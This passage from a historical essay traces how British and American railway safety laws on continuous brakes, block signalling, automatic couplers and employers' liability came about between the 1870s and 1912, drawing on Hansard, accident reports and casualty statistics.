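The second condition caused most of the trouble. Many companies liked a simple vacuum brake, which the driver applied by sucking air out of a pipe running along the train. If the pipe came apart, air rushed in and the brakes released, whereas an automatic brake would have applied itself. The simple brake was cheap to buy and easy to understand, and it usually worked. Adams thought its reliability made it more dangerous, because crews would come to trust it. He predicted that companies would keep using non-automatic brakes until one caused a catastrophe too large to forget.

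By March 1878 only 21 of more than a hundred companies had replied to the circular, according to De La Warr. The most stubborn was the London and North Western, which carried about a tenth of the country's passengers. Its rules allowed staff to use its brake only in emergencies. In August 1877 one of its trains, running at about 40 miles an hour near Warrington, had about 1,500 yards' warning of a gap in the track and still ran into it at six miles an hour. Afterwards some of the wheels were hot and others were cold, because four men had put on the brakes at different times.

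The Board wrote to the directors that they would bear "a heavy personal responsibility" if such a brake led to deaths. The chairman, Richard Moon, told shareholders that no man in his senses would risk trains with a self-acting brake, and that Parliament would not dare to pass the Commission's 500-yard rule. By June 1879 the company had fitted its own brake to 2,052 carriages. The company's locomotive superintendent had helped invent the design and owned part of it.

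The Board's side had a conflict of interest too. Its conditions pointed almost directly to Westinghouse's brake, as Adams noted, and few rivals met them all. Tyler, who had just retired as head of the inspectorate, then announced that he was considering an offer to join Westinghouse's company, which he later accepted. At the meeting where he disclosed this, one engineer called his paper on brakes an elaborate puff. Tyler had been open about the offer, and the Newark results did not depend on his opinion, but companies could now more easily dismiss the inspectors' advice as salesmanship.

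In 1878 Parliament extended to brakes the reporting requirement that had seemed to work for signals. A short Act made each company report twice a year which brake it used, which of the Board's conditions the brake met, how many engines and carriages were fitted with it, and every time it failed. According to Hansard, Lord Carlingford, a former President of the Board, told a peer with railway interests that the returns would keep him and other "Railway potentates" under the eye of the public.

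The first return showed continuous brakes on 16 per cent of passenger engines and 21 per cent of carriages at the end of 1878. In the previous six months the companies had fitted 127 of about 4,000 engines and 1,200 of about 32,000 carriages. At that pace they would have needed more than ten years to finish the carriages and about thirteen for the engines. A minister also told the Commons that most of the carriages fitted in 1878 had received brakes that failed the Board's conditions (Hansard).

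Publicity did much less for brakes than for interlocking. This may be partly because the signalling forms counted how often a company had done what inspectors asked, so nearly every improvement was in the right direction. But companies disagreed about which brakes to buy, and some of their engineers had patents or friends to support. A company could report rapid progress while fitting its trains with brakes it would later have to replace.

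In 1879 the MP William Baxter asked the Commons to require railway companies to fit brakes that met the Board's conditions. He pointed out that the Board had been warning companies about weak brakes since 1858. He cited an analysis of 1,234 accidents in 1870–76, in which officials thought better brakes could have prevented or lessened 952. That figure is probably an upper limit on the number prevented, because it includes crashes that would still have happened at a lower speed. He also reported that three-quarters of American passenger cars already had continuous brakes.

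The railway MPs who replied in Hansard made some reasonable points. Colonel Makins said that his company could not get the brakes it had ordered, and that inventors would double their prices once the law forced companies to buy. Another director, Tennant, recalled that an Act of 1868 had required trains to have a means of communication approved by the Board. The Board approved one design and then withdrew its approval, and the Act became a dead letter. He feared the same would happen with brakes. But Baxter's proposal would have allowed any brake that met the Board's conditions. Three already did, so companies could have chosen among them, and inventors could have added new designs.

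Cost was a weaker objection. At Peel's figures of £100 for an engine and £35 for a carriage, fitting the brakes to every passenger train in the country would have cost about £1.5 million, enough to build about 44 miles of railway at the average cost in Galton's 1858 report. Baxter could not move his resolution under the rules of the House, and brakes remained voluntary for another ten years. Other attempts included a Railway Regulation Bill that, according to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* for 19 May 1886, got a second reading and went to a select committee.

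### Armagh, 12 June 1889

The catastrophe Adams had predicted happened at Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* gives the findings of Major-General C. S. Hutchinson's investigation and the evidence of fifteen witnesses.

A Sunday school excursion of about 940 people, most of them children, was going from Armagh to the seaside at Warrenpoint. Just outside Armagh the line climbed for more than three miles, mostly at 1 in 75. The driver, Thomas McGrath, had never driven on this line. He had been told to expect 13 vehicles and objected when he found 15. The stationmaster answered that other drivers did not grumble about taking an excursion. McGrath then decided his engine could manage the climb and turned down a push from the next train's engine.

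He left at 10.15, and at 10.33 the train stalled about 200 yards from the top of the slope. James Elliott, the company clerk in charge of the excursion, decided to divide the train. The engine would take the first five vehicles to the next station, a mile and a half on, and come back for the other ten.

The train's continuous brake was the simple vacuum kind, so when a guard parted the pipe between the fifth and sixth vehicles, it released on the last ten. Only a hand brake in the rear van and some stones that the crew had put behind the wheels now held them. As McGrath tried to start, his engine rolled back a foot or so and nudged the carriages behind. They crushed the stones and began to run down the hill. Elliott and the guards could not stop them.

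The ordinary 10.35 train had meanwhile left Armagh, a little more than twenty minutes after the excursion. The rules allowed this because the line still used time intervals, and one passenger train could follow another after ten minutes. The driver of the 10.35 saw the runaway carriages about 500 yards away and had slowed to about five miles an hour when they hit his train at about 40. The collision destroyed the last three vehicles of the excursion. By 8 July, when Hutchinson signed his report, 78 people had died, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and 260 were injured.

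To find out what had gone wrong, Hutchinson reassembled the train with the same engine, twelve of the same vehicles and three similar ones, and nearly 40 tons of weight in place of the passengers. An experienced driver took it up the hill without difficulty. When Hutchinson had the train divided at the top and bumped the last ten vehicles, the hand brake held them. He concluded that on 12 June either the guard had not put the brake on fully, or one of the passengers crowded into the van had moved the handle. He put most of the blame on Elliott, who gave evidence from prison.

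Besides identifying a clerk's bad decision and a badly applied hand brake, Hutchinson asked what would have made those mistakes harmless. An automatic brake would have locked the wheels of the last ten vehicles when the pipe was parted, regardless of the hand brake. He wrote that such a brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision.

He claimed less for the block system. It would have kept the second train at Armagh, because the first had not cleared the section. The ten carriages would still have run away, but they would have lost speed on the level ground near the station and struck either a standing engine or the end of a siding. He thought this would have "considerably mitigated" the result. Interlocking was irrelevant, since nobody had set a signal or a pair of points wrongly.

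The Board had required the block system on new lines for years, using its power to refuse openings. This line had opened in 1864, before the requirement, so it was not covered. According to Hansard, a minister confirmed in the Commons that the line's owner, the Great Northern Railway of Ireland, used the block system on 23 of its 518 miles. The company owned no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's conditions.

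### The Act of 1889

Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the President of the Board of Trade, had promised Parliament a Bill on automatic brakes if the inspector found that they would have prevented the Armagh collision. Hutchinson reported on 8 July, and Hicks Beach introduced a Bill on 15 July. It went well beyond the issues raised by the collision, and included safer wagon couplings and the replacement of level crossings with bridges.

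Parliament was about to rise for the summer, so opponents could defeat the Bill by using up time. Hansard records that on 23 July Hicks Beach offered to give up the coupling clauses because of "very large and persistent opposition". A member still objected, and Hicks Beach withdrew the Bill and brought in a shorter one on 30 July, containing only measures "to which I believe no objection can be taken". During its second reading on 2 August, someone questioned whether the quorum of forty MPs was present, and Hansard records that a count found forty. The Bill became law on 30 August, 79 days after the collision.

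The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* let the Board order any company to adopt the block system and interlock points and signals on its passenger lines, and to fit continuous brakes to its passenger trains. These were the main measures that inspectors had been recommending for years. The brakes had to meet the same five conditions, slightly reworded, that every company had received twelve years earlier in the 1877 circular.

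The Act required a company to act only once the Board gave an order. Each order had its own deadline and could allow exceptions. Before giving an order, the Board had to consider how much traffic the line carried and listen to the company. This gave small branch lines some protection, but it also gave companies a chance to bargain for time.

If a company disobeyed, the Board could ask the Railway and Canal Commission, a court for railway disputes, to order the company to comply. The Act set no fine for disobedience, which was not necessarily a weakness, because a rich company might simply pay a fixed fine and keep disobeying. A company that ignored the Commission's order would be defying a court, and paying once would not free it from the duty to comply.

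The Act also dealt with companies that could not afford the work. A railway could borrow only up to a legal limit, and it had already promised its revenue to existing lenders. The Act let a company raise whatever capital sum the Board certified by issuing new debentures, which are loans secured on its business, at up to 5 per cent interest. The new lenders could rank equally with the old ones or be paid before them. According to Hansard, the Earl of Morley called this "a very strong" power and assumed that only very poor and small railways would use it. The power reduced the value of existing loans to pay for brakes, and it took away a company's best excuse for delay, which was that it could not raise the money.

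The 1889 Act met the tests for an enforceable rule much better than anything since 1840. Its duties were specific, an inspector could see whether a company had fitted the equipment, and each order had a date. Byles recorded that the block system reached the remaining passenger lines after the Act. The burden fell mostly on companies that had done little before. Festipedia's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1889* describes a major impact on the Ffestiniog, a small Welsh line. The big companies had fitted much of the equipment before anyone could order them to, so the Act was not the only cause of later improvements in passenger safety.

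### What had changed since Shipton

There is a strong case that the Armagh disaster forced Parliament to act. The collision killed more than twice as many people as Shipton had, including many children, and the government had a Bill before the Commons within five weeks. Without Armagh, a brake law would probably have passed some years later than August 1889.

But Shipton is evidence against the view that outrage was enough. It too killed dozens of people, and the official report on it also named continuous brakes as the remedy. The collisions at Abbots Ripton in 1876 killed or injured another 72. Shipton was followed by brake trials, a royal commission's report, a circular and a law requiring companies to file returns, but none of these required companies to fit continuous brakes.

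The biggest difference was probably the number of companies that stood to lose from a compulsory law. In 1879 it would have hit nearly all of them, because about four-fifths of passenger carriages had no continuous brake and the country's most important railway was openly hostile to the automatic kind. In August 1889 Lord Balfour told the Lords that a very large number of passenger vehicles had continuous brakes and only "some companies" were behind. Several brakes in regular use met all the conditions, and the Brighton company had published a list of accidents that its automatic brakes had prevented. Companies that had already paid for good brakes had little reason to defend rivals that had not.

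The government had also run out of milder options. In 1878 ministers could reasonably hope that publicity would work for brakes as it had for signalling. But after eleven years of brake returns, a company with 518 miles of line still had no brake that met the conditions, so Hicks Beach could call such companies "recalcitrant" with little fear of contradiction.

The minister's promise about the inspector's report also mattered. In 1889 he had said in advance what he would do if the report blamed the brake, so Hutchinson's finding led directly to a Bill. Yolland's findings at Walton Junction in 1867 had gone to a Board that did not want more power.

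Fear of being seen to oppose a safety law so soon after 78 deaths may well have helped keep the companies quiet, but it did not silence everyone. Goods wagons crushed railwaymen between their buffers every year, and the union's executive wanted the coupling clause kept. An MP who supported the clause blamed its defeat less on the railway companies than on the owners of private wagons, who would have had to alter their wagons. These owners fought the clause within six weeks of Armagh and won. Interlocking, which had as little to do with the collision as couplings did, faced no such opposition and became law.

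## The United States, 1869–1908: automatic couplers and air brakes become law

In March 1893 Congress passed the kind of coupling law that Parliament had dropped after Armagh. No single disaster prompted it. American states had first tried to make railroads safer through publicity, most famously in Massachusetts, which set up a three-member Board of Railroad Commissioners in 1869. The board had to investigate every fatal accident and could demand information from any railroad in the state. If it thought a company needed repairs, new equipment or a different way of running trains, it could not order the changes, but it told the company in writing and reported the matter to the legislature.

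The board's leading member was Charles Francis Adams Jr., the grandson and great-grandson of presidents. According to *Adams and the Sunshine Commission*, he gave up law after the Civil War, chose railroads as the largest field of the day, and published articles about them until he was well known enough to claim an official post. Adams compared the board to a lens that would focus scattered public opinion on one company at a time.

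Crafts, in *State Railroad Commissions* (1883), an admiring account of the board's first ten years, argues that the board was effective because it lacked power and so had to give reasons that would persuade people. This is only part of the explanation, because the legislature could turn an ignored recommendation into a law. Crafts points out that nobody disputed its right to regulate the railroads. Some managers had accepted the board in 1869 because they expected something stricter if they defeated it.

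### What publicity did after Revere

On the evening of 26 August 1871, an Eastern Railroad express from Boston ran into the back of a local train standing at Revere, killing 29 people and injuring 57. American Heritage's *The Great Rail Wreck At Revere* describes how the company let this happen. Its rules held a line of trains at a junction, one of them for almost an hour, until a locomotive that had broken down ten miles away arrived. A telegraph line ran beside the track, but the company did not use it to direct trains. When the trains moved off, the driver of the express did not know the local was ahead of him. The local's tail lights were two plain red lanterns, and the express had only hand brakes.

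Adams held a thorough inquiry. One conductor testified that he had often complained about the hand brakes and the superintendent always told him to do the best he could. Men from other railroads testified that they had used Westinghouse's air brake for up to two years, and one company had used the telegraph since 1857. This made it hard for the Eastern to argue that the remedies were untried.

Massachusetts railroads then changed quickly. In *Novel Appliances*, a chapter of his 1879 book on accidents, Adams recalls that presidents and superintendents insisted their old hand brakes were better than Westinghouse's. The railroads had fitted train brakes to 415 cars a year after Revere and to 997 two years after it. In 1877 the board reported that nearly all the railroads had adopted them. Almost no cars had the Miller platform, a stronger car end that helped stop one car from crushing the next,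 in 1871, but 94 per cent did in 1878. British companies had continuous brakes on only about a fifth of their carriages by then. In the seven years after Revere, the state's railroads carried about 230 million passengers, and only two died from causes outside their control.

The board probably deserves less credit for this than Adams gave it. The collision cost the Eastern about half a million dollars in damages, and Crafts writes that it alerted other managers to the risk of draining their own treasuries the same way. Air brakes also spread on passenger trains in states without such a board. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, concludes that American railroads had almost finished switching their passenger trains to air brakes by about 1877. Massachusetts had been behind some other states in 1871, so the board may mainly have helped it catch up.

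Managers were also readier to buy equipment than to change how they ran trains. Schwantes, in *Can All Be As Safe By Any Other System*, argues that American managers resisted new operating practices until governments regulated them directly, partly because of the cost of more telegraph and dispatching facilities. The board also depended on who its members were. Crafts complained that in 1883 Governor Benjamin Butler had abandoned the principle by which earlier governors had chosen commissioners. The Eastern had hired Butler as its counsel after Revere.

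The board's clearest failure was in protecting freight crews. Their injuries came one at a time, so there was no single disaster like Revere to investigate, and the courts still rejected most injured trainmen's claims. In its 1886 report, the board thought the states could solve the problem by acting together, but two years later it wanted Congress to step in.

### Why one company could not solve the coupler problem

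By Usselman's counts, 92 per cent of American passenger cars had automatic air brakes in 1889, but fewer than 8 per cent of freight cars did. A passenger car usually ran in its owner's trains, but a freight car went wherever its load went, often over several companies' lines. At each stop, a crew had to couple it to whatever car stood next to it, so an automatic coupler helped only if that car had a compatible one.

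Suppose two companies, A and B, own 1,000 freight cars each, and the cars mix so thoroughly that any car is equally likely to stand next to one of A's or one of B's. Fitting a car costs $75, the figure that opponents of the 1893 Act gave Congress. If A fits all its cars and B does nothing, A spends $75,000. The joints in the two companies' trains then divide as follows:

- A quarter join two of A's cars, and these couple automatically.
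- Half join one of A's cars to one of B's, and a worker still has to go between them.
- A quarter join two of B's cars, and nothing has changed.

So A has paid for all its cars and made a quarter of the joints safe, and B's crews benefit equally, though B has paid nothing. Suppose that making every joint safe would be worth $150,000 to each company, through faster work and fewer injured men to replace. A company that equips its cars alone spends $75,000 and gets a quarter of that benefit, $37,500, so it loses $37,500. If both companies equip their cars, each spends $75,000 and gets $150,000, a gain of $75,000.

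With only two companies, A could go first and reasonably expect B to follow, since B would then gain $112,500 by spending $75,000. A company that owned 5 per cent of the country's freight cars could not expect the same of its rivals. If it fitted automatic couplers to all its cars before anyone else did, only one joint in 400 would be automatic (5 per cent of 5 per cent), and its rivals would have hardly any more reason to follow than before.

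In practice, cars did not mix this thoroughly, and companies that could keep their cars together gained more from fitting air brakes. Usselman notes that several western railroads, including the Union Pacific and the Northern Pacific, were early to put air brakes on freight trains. They had steep mountain lines, and common ownership made it easier for them to act together. According to Stanford University, 75 to 80 per cent of Northern Pacific freight cars had air brakes by 1891.

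Air brakes had a similar problem, because one car without an air pipe cut off the brakes on every car behind it.

### A standard coupler and a brake for fifty cars

Some states tried to require safer couplers, but this made it harder to agree on a single design. Scientific American's *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers* reported in the 1880s that New York, Massachusetts and Michigan had passed such laws before the industry had settled on a design. A car built to satisfy one state's law could meet a car from the next state with a different approved coupler. Railroads reported 47 styles of coupler in use in the year to June 1891, according to figures from President Benjamin Harrison that Chief Justice Fuller later quoted in a Supreme Court opinion.

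Schwantes finds in *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American Railroad Industry* that voluntary railroad associations usually published reports and then faded away without reforming anything. The Master Car Builders' Association, which brought together the officials in charge of the companies' cars, did better. It tested many coupler designs, and in 1888, as Linda Hall Library explains, it obtained a partial waiver of the patent rights over Janney's type, which became the standard. The contour, the shape of the face where two couplers meet, mattered most because a shared contour let couplers from different makers lock together. Vantuono, in *Mechanical focus*, traces the contour on American freight cars today back to the 1888 design.

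The standard settled which coupler to buy, but no company had to buy one. In the same year, fewer than a tenth of the nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers, and Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* concludes that everybody seemed to be waiting for everyone else. The Pennsylvania Railroad did persuade and pressure other companies into adopting common operating rules in these years, as Schwantes shows, but reprinting a rule book is much cheaper than refitting a million cars.

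Brakes also faced a technical obstacle. In 1886 and 1887 the Master Car Builders tested freight brakes on fifty-car trains near Burlington, Iowa. Westinghouse's brake worked well on short trains but badly on these. It was applied by a drop in air pressure, which began at the front of the train and took time to travel back along the pipe. The front cars braked before the rear ones, which ran into them hard enough to wreck cars and freight.

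Westinghouse spent about three months on the problem. According to Usselman, he enlarged the pipe and changed each car's valve so that it also released air from the pipe when the pressure dropped suddenly. The signal to brake then passed from car to car almost at once. That autumn, according to Lorenzo Coffin, who was there, a fifty-car train going downhill at 40 miles an hour stopped in under 500 feet with hardly a jolt. Coffin wrote his account, *Safety Appliances on the Railroads*, from memory in 1902, and he gives himself plenty of credit in it.

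The railroads organised these trials themselves. Coffin overheard Godfrey Rhodes, the Burlington road's car-builder and chairman of the testing committee, explain why they were paying for them. Rhodes expected campaigners to get a law passed before long, and said, "we want to know what it will be safe to buy". If Coffin remembered this correctly, the prospect of regulation was already affecting companies' behaviour six years before the Act, so the trials aren't good evidence that the railroads didn't need a law.

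### How Coffin and the unions got a law

Coffin was a farmer who became an Iowa railroad commissioner in 1883. Iowa law required the commission to investigate serious accidents, but the commission had not investigated injuries to trainmen, which it regarded as an unavoidable part of the job. Coffin began investigating them. He wrote to every religious and family newspaper in the country, once mailing more than two thousand letters in a day. In 1890 Iowa passed a safety-appliance law that he had drafted.

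Coffin had no national figures at first, so he took the casualties that Iowa's railroads had reported and scaled them up by miles of track. A railroad official told him to use the number of locomotives instead, since eastern lines ran about ten trains for every one in Iowa. The new total was so large that Coffin was afraid to publish it. When he gave his estimates to a conference of state commissioners in Washington, they protested that he must be wrong. They had not asked their railroads for the numbers, though these had been available all along. When Kentucky's commissioners went home and asked, they found that his estimate had been too low.

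The ICC's first proper statistics, for 1889, attributed about 300 deaths and 6,800 injuries to coupling. Aldrich says these figures helped spread the new equipment, though companies had already begun fitting it because it also made them more productive. Harrison asked Congress for a law in four successive annual messages, and compared the danger trainmen faced to that faced by soldiers in wartime. By his figures, 2,660 railroad employees died in the year to June 1891. That was far more than died in any one collision, and officials could publish a new total every year.

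Invention & Technology calls the railroad unions, known as brotherhoods, surprisingly passive in the 1880s. But Coffin obtained resolutions at their conventions from organisations representing more than a hundred thousand men. In Washington, the ICC's secretary, Edward Moseley, collected casualty reports and lobbied for the bill. Massachusetts later thanked Moseley for getting it through Congress, which annoyed Coffin, who called himself the chief actor. It is difficult to divide the credit between them.

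The railroads were divided over the law. Coffin recalled that nearly all the southern railroads were bitterly hostile, while the Vanderbilt lines privately encouraged him. The president of the Pennsylvania Railroad told a Senate committee that his company did not need a law because it was already fitting the equipment and would finish before the bill's deadline. But northern companies that had paid for new equipment still had to accept unequipped cars from other lines, so their crews were still in danger. This gave them a stronger reason to want a law than British companies had in 1889, because an American company's couplers were of little use until its neighbours had them too, whereas a British company with good brakes lost little if a distant rival had bad ones.

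The bill passed the Senate in February 1893 with ten votes against. In the House, opponents kept members up all night on 21 February, trying to force an adjournment that would have killed it. The Speaker broke the deadlock by promising to bring the bill up on a day when special rules required a two-thirds majority. Opponents had read out telegrams from southern railroad workers who said they did not want the law. Coffin answered by putting a pamphlet of the brotherhoods' resolutions on every member's desk. On 27 February the House passed the bill 181 to 85, three votes more than required.

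### What the Act required

Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* covered companies that carried traffic between states. It imposed four main duties:

- From 1 January 1898 every locomotive in interstate traffic needed a power brake on its driving wheels and equipment for working the train's brakes. Enough cars had to have power brakes for the engineer to control the train's speed without men using the hand brakes.
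- From the same date, a company could not haul a car in interstate traffic unless its couplers locked automatically on impact and workers could uncouple them without going between the cars.
- From 1 July 1895 cars needed secure handholds on their ends and sides.
- From the same date, freight cars had to have their drawbars, the bars that carry the couplers, at a standard height.

The law specified what a coupler had to do and let the companies decide how to meet that requirement. The companies could also set the drawbar height through the American Railway Association, and the ICC would set it only if they failed to. McDonald records that the ICC adopted the association's standard in June 1893, three months after the Act.

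The coupler rule applied to the company that hauled a car, even if another company owned it. In the example above, A would break the law by pulling one of B's cars that lacked automatic couplers, so B would have to fit them or stop sending those cars over A's line. A separate section let a company that had fitted enough brakes refuse cars whose brakes were missing or incompatible with its own. Companies that had complied could therefore press the others to do the same. Because everyone had the same deadline, they also no longer had to wonder whether the others would follow.

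The $100 fine also worked better against an unfitted car than against a broken coupler. Fitting a car cost $75, less than a single fine, and an unfitted car broke the law every time a company used it. Even if inspectors caught only one trip in fifty, the expected fines would reach $100 after fifty trips. US district attorneys had to sue once they had verified information about a violation, and the ICC had to report to them any violations it learned of.

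The Act also provided that an employee injured by an unlawful car had not assumed the risk, even if he had known about the car and stayed in his job. Crews handled the cars every day and usually knew which ones were dangerous, and under the old rule that knowledge could defeat their claims.

The ICC could extend the deadlines after a hearing, and the companies asked it to. In about 1898 the Pennsylvania, which had promised to finish early, had equipped only about half its cars and asked for five more years. Many companies blamed the depression of the 1890s, which had hurt the industry. But according to Coffin, the first company named on the petition for more time was the Chicago & Alton, which had paid its regular 8 per cent dividend throughout the depression. The ICC granted two years and then another seven months, to 1 August 1900.

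### Loopholes and the courts

Four days after the final deadline, a brakeman named Johnson was working on a Southern Pacific train at Promontory, Utah, and had orders to couple the engine to a dining car. The engine had a Janney coupler and the dining car had a Miller hook. Both were automatic, but they would not lock with each other, so Johnson had to go between the engine and the car. The bumpers crushed his hand, and a doctor amputated it above the wrist.

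Johnson sued and lost in the lower courts. The appeals court held that the company had obeyed the law because each vehicle had an automatic coupler. On this reading, a company could fit any of dozens of incompatible couplers and leave its crews in as much danger as before. The court also held that a locomotive was not a "car", and that an empty dining car waiting for its next train was not moving interstate traffic.

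In *Johnson v Southern Pacific* (1904) the Supreme Court rejected all three points. Fuller's opinion held that Congress had wanted to keep men from going between cars, so the couplers on the two vehicles had to work together. "Any car" included locomotives, which make more couplings than most cars, and an empty car was as dangerous as a full one. The company had argued for reading the Act narrowly because it imposed penalties, but Fuller replied that courts should not read a law so strictly that they defeat its obvious purpose. The Court ordered a new trial without awarding Johnson damages.

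Congress had already closed much of this gap. From September 1903 a second Act covered all trains and vehicles on any railroad engaged in interstate commerce, so a company could no longer escape the law by showing that a particular car had stayed inside one state. The Act applied whether or not the couplers were of the same make. It also replaced the vague requirement for a "sufficient" number of brakes with the 50 per cent minimum, and let the ICC raise it. McDonald reports that the ICC raised it to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910.

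A company could still argue that it had fitted the right equipment and taken reasonable care to maintain it. McDonald explains that the Supreme Court removed this defence in *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v Taylor* (1908). If the equipment did not meet the Act's standard, the company was responsible, however careful it had been. British opponents of compulsion had worried that prescribing a device would give companies an excuse in court. In the United States it removed one, because Congress had changed the injured worker's legal position in the same Act and the courts then read the duty broadly.

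### How much safer coupling became

McDonald reprints a table from the *Railway Age Gazette* of trainmen killed and injured while coupling and uncoupling cars. It leaves out other employees, so its totals for 1893 are lower than McChord's. Dividing them by the number of trainmen gives these rates for selected years:

| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
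| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1896 | 162,876 | 157 | 6,457 | 0.96 | 39.6 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

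From 1893 to 1908 the death rate fell by 59 per cent and the injury rate by 77 per cent. The Act can't explain the whole decline, because deaths fell from 310 to 181 in 1893–94, when the coupler deadline was still years away.

The depression probably explains much of that first drop. Railroads employed 11 per cent fewer trainmen in 1894, which accounts for only about a quarter of the fall in deaths. But the men who remained had less traffic to handle and were probably more experienced than those who had lost their jobs. Aldrich notes that in later decades, too, work became more dangerous in booms, when companies hired inexperienced workers.

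To allow for the depression, we can compare 1893 with 1899, when the railroads employed almost the same number of trainmen. Coupling deaths and injuries were both 42 per cent lower in 1899. The year 1893 does not seem to have been unusually bad, since Aldrich gives the same death rate, 1.73, for 1889. So coupling had become considerably safer before the final deadline, and new equipment is the most likely reason. About a quarter of railroad equipment had automatic couplers when the Act passed. About four years later, according to Coffin, a little under half of cars met the law.

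It is hard to call this fitting voluntary. Companies that bought couplers in 1896 knew the law would soon require them, and if Rhodes was typical, some had been preparing for a law since 1886. But companies also had their own reasons to fit the equipment, and some would have continued without an Act. It is impossible to separate the two motives using the casualty figures.

The years around the deadline are better evidence for the Act. The injury rate fell from 28.3 in 1899 to 11.4 in 1901, while employment was growing, so the depression cannot be the cause. If the table uses the ICC's statistical years, which ended on 30 June, 1901 is the first year almost entirely after the deadline. The timing also fits the two-company example. When half the cars have automatic couplers, only about a quarter of the joints are safe, so most of the benefit comes when the last companies comply.

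The improvement in deaths is less clear. The death rate averaged 1.04 per thousand trainmen a year in 1894–99 and 0.83 in 1901–08, a fall of only a fifth, while the average injury rate fell by nearly two-thirds. The *Railway Age Gazette* suggested that companies had begun reporting accidents more fully, which would hide some of the improvement. That is plausible, but fuller reporting should have affected injuries more than deaths, because a death is harder to leave out of a report. Heavier traffic after 1900 may also have kept the death rate from falling further.

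At the 1893 rates, coupling accidents would have killed 486 trainmen in 1908 and injured about 13,700. At the 1899 rates, they would have killed 283 and injured about 8,000. They actually killed 198 and injured 3,116. The first comparison probably overstates the Act's effect, because it includes every other change since 1893. The second leaves out the effect of any cars that companies had fitted early because of the Act, but it still implies about 85 fewer deaths and 4,800 fewer injuries in 1908.

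Braking improved more slowly. By Aldrich's figures, falls from cars and collisions with overhead obstructions killed 3.25 trainmen per thousand in 1889, 2.44 in 1895 and 2.03 in 1901. Until 1903 the law required only a "sufficient" number of cars with air brakes, so many men still had to work on the roofs.

The death rate for trainmen from all causes rose from 6.45 per thousand in 1895 to 7.35 in 1901. The rates for coupling and braking deaths both fell over that period, but the rate for all other causes rose from 2.81 to 4.54.

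## 1880–1916: employers' liability, working hours and compulsory accident reports

By 1901 most deaths among American trainmen came from accidents other than coupling and braking, such as collisions and derailments, and no single device could have prevented them all. Another approach, which neither country's law took in 1880, was to make a company pay whenever a worker was hurt and leave it to find the cheapest precautions.

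### Three ways to lose a lawsuit

An injured American railroad worker had to prove that the company had been negligent. Even then, the company could defeat his claim by invoking the fellow-servant rule or assumption of risk, or by showing that he had been careless himself (contributory negligence).

A brakeman who fell from a ladder on the side of a car could be left without compensation for any of three reasons. If the engineer had braked too sharply, a fellow servant was to blame. If a rung was loose and the brakeman had known about it for a week, he had assumed the risk. If he was climbing with one hand because he had a lantern in the other, a court could find that he had contributed to the fall.

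Aldrich cites surveys from about 1900 in which only about half of fatal work accidents led to any payment, and those payments averaged about half a year's wages. That averages to about a quarter of a year's wages per death, or $200 for a man earning $800 a year. This fits Aldrich's estimate that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200.

### How the law changed

Britain acted first, with the Employers' Liability Act of 1880, which let a railway worker sue his employer over the negligence of anyone in charge of signals, points, an engine or a train. Under such a law, Nicholas Farwell, the Massachusetts driver who lost his case in 1842, could have claimed damages for the switchman's mistake. But the worker still had to prove negligence, and employers could ask him to sign away his right to sue.

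The Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 removed the need to prove fault. A railway company now owed a fixed payment for most injuries at work. For a death, it owed the family three years' earnings, with a minimum of £150 and a maximum of £300. Figures in *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (Esbester, 2006) show the effect on the Great Western Railway. In 1898 the company paid just under £8,600 to injured passengers and employees together. In 1913 it paid just under £32,000 to employees and about £5,100 to passengers.

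The American employers' liability law took two attempts. In 1906 Congress made railroads and other carriers liable to any employee injured through a fellow worker's negligence. Two cases over firemen killed on interstate trains, allegedly through the fault of other employees, soon reached the Supreme Court. In the *Employers' Liability Cases* (1908), Justice White's opinion accepted that Congress could regulate the relations between a railroad and the crew of an interstate train, though three other justices declined to endorse that part. But the Act also covered clerks, repair shops and purely local branch lines, which Congress had no power to regulate. The Court could not separate the valid part from the rest, so it struck down the whole Act, and the claims over the firemen's deaths failed.

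Three months later the House took up a narrower bill, printed in the Congressional Record (1908). It covered only railroads, and within the states only workers injured while engaged in interstate commerce. It made four main changes:

- A company was liable for the negligence of any of its employees, which ended the fellow-servant rule for these workers.
- A worker's own carelessness reduced his damages in proportion instead of cancelling them.
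- If the company had broken a safety law and this had contributed to the injury, it could not plead contributory negligence or assumption of risk at all.
- Contracts that exempted the company from this liability were void.

If a jury put a worker's loss at $3,000 and found him one-third to blame, he would get $2,000 under the bill and nothing under the old rule. If a coupler that violated the Safety Appliance Acts had contributed to the accident, he would get the full $3,000. Breaking a safety law could therefore cost a company far more than the $100 fine. But companies could still plead assumption of risk where no safety law applied, so a worker who knew that a stretch of track was bad could lose his case.

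Charles Littlefield, a Republican from Maine, opposed the bill, arguing that only two or three states had tried anything like its rule on contributory negligence and that nobody could yet tell whether it worked. In his minority report, he also denied that the fellow-servant rule had anything to do with the movement or safety of trains. Critics of the 1906 Act had told the Supreme Court that workers would take less care if they could recover damages despite their own negligence. That argument has some merit, but a trainman who might lose a leg already had a strong reason to be careful, while the company that chose the track, equipment and timetable had previously had much less.

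The bill became law on 22 April 1908. Companies could hope to defeat it in court, as they had defeated the first Act, until the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in the *Second Employers' Liability Cases* in January 1912. New York passed a compensation law on the European model in 1910, and forty-four states did the same between 1911 and 1921. Railroad workers in interstate commerce stayed under the federal law, which still required them to prove negligence.

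### What a death cost

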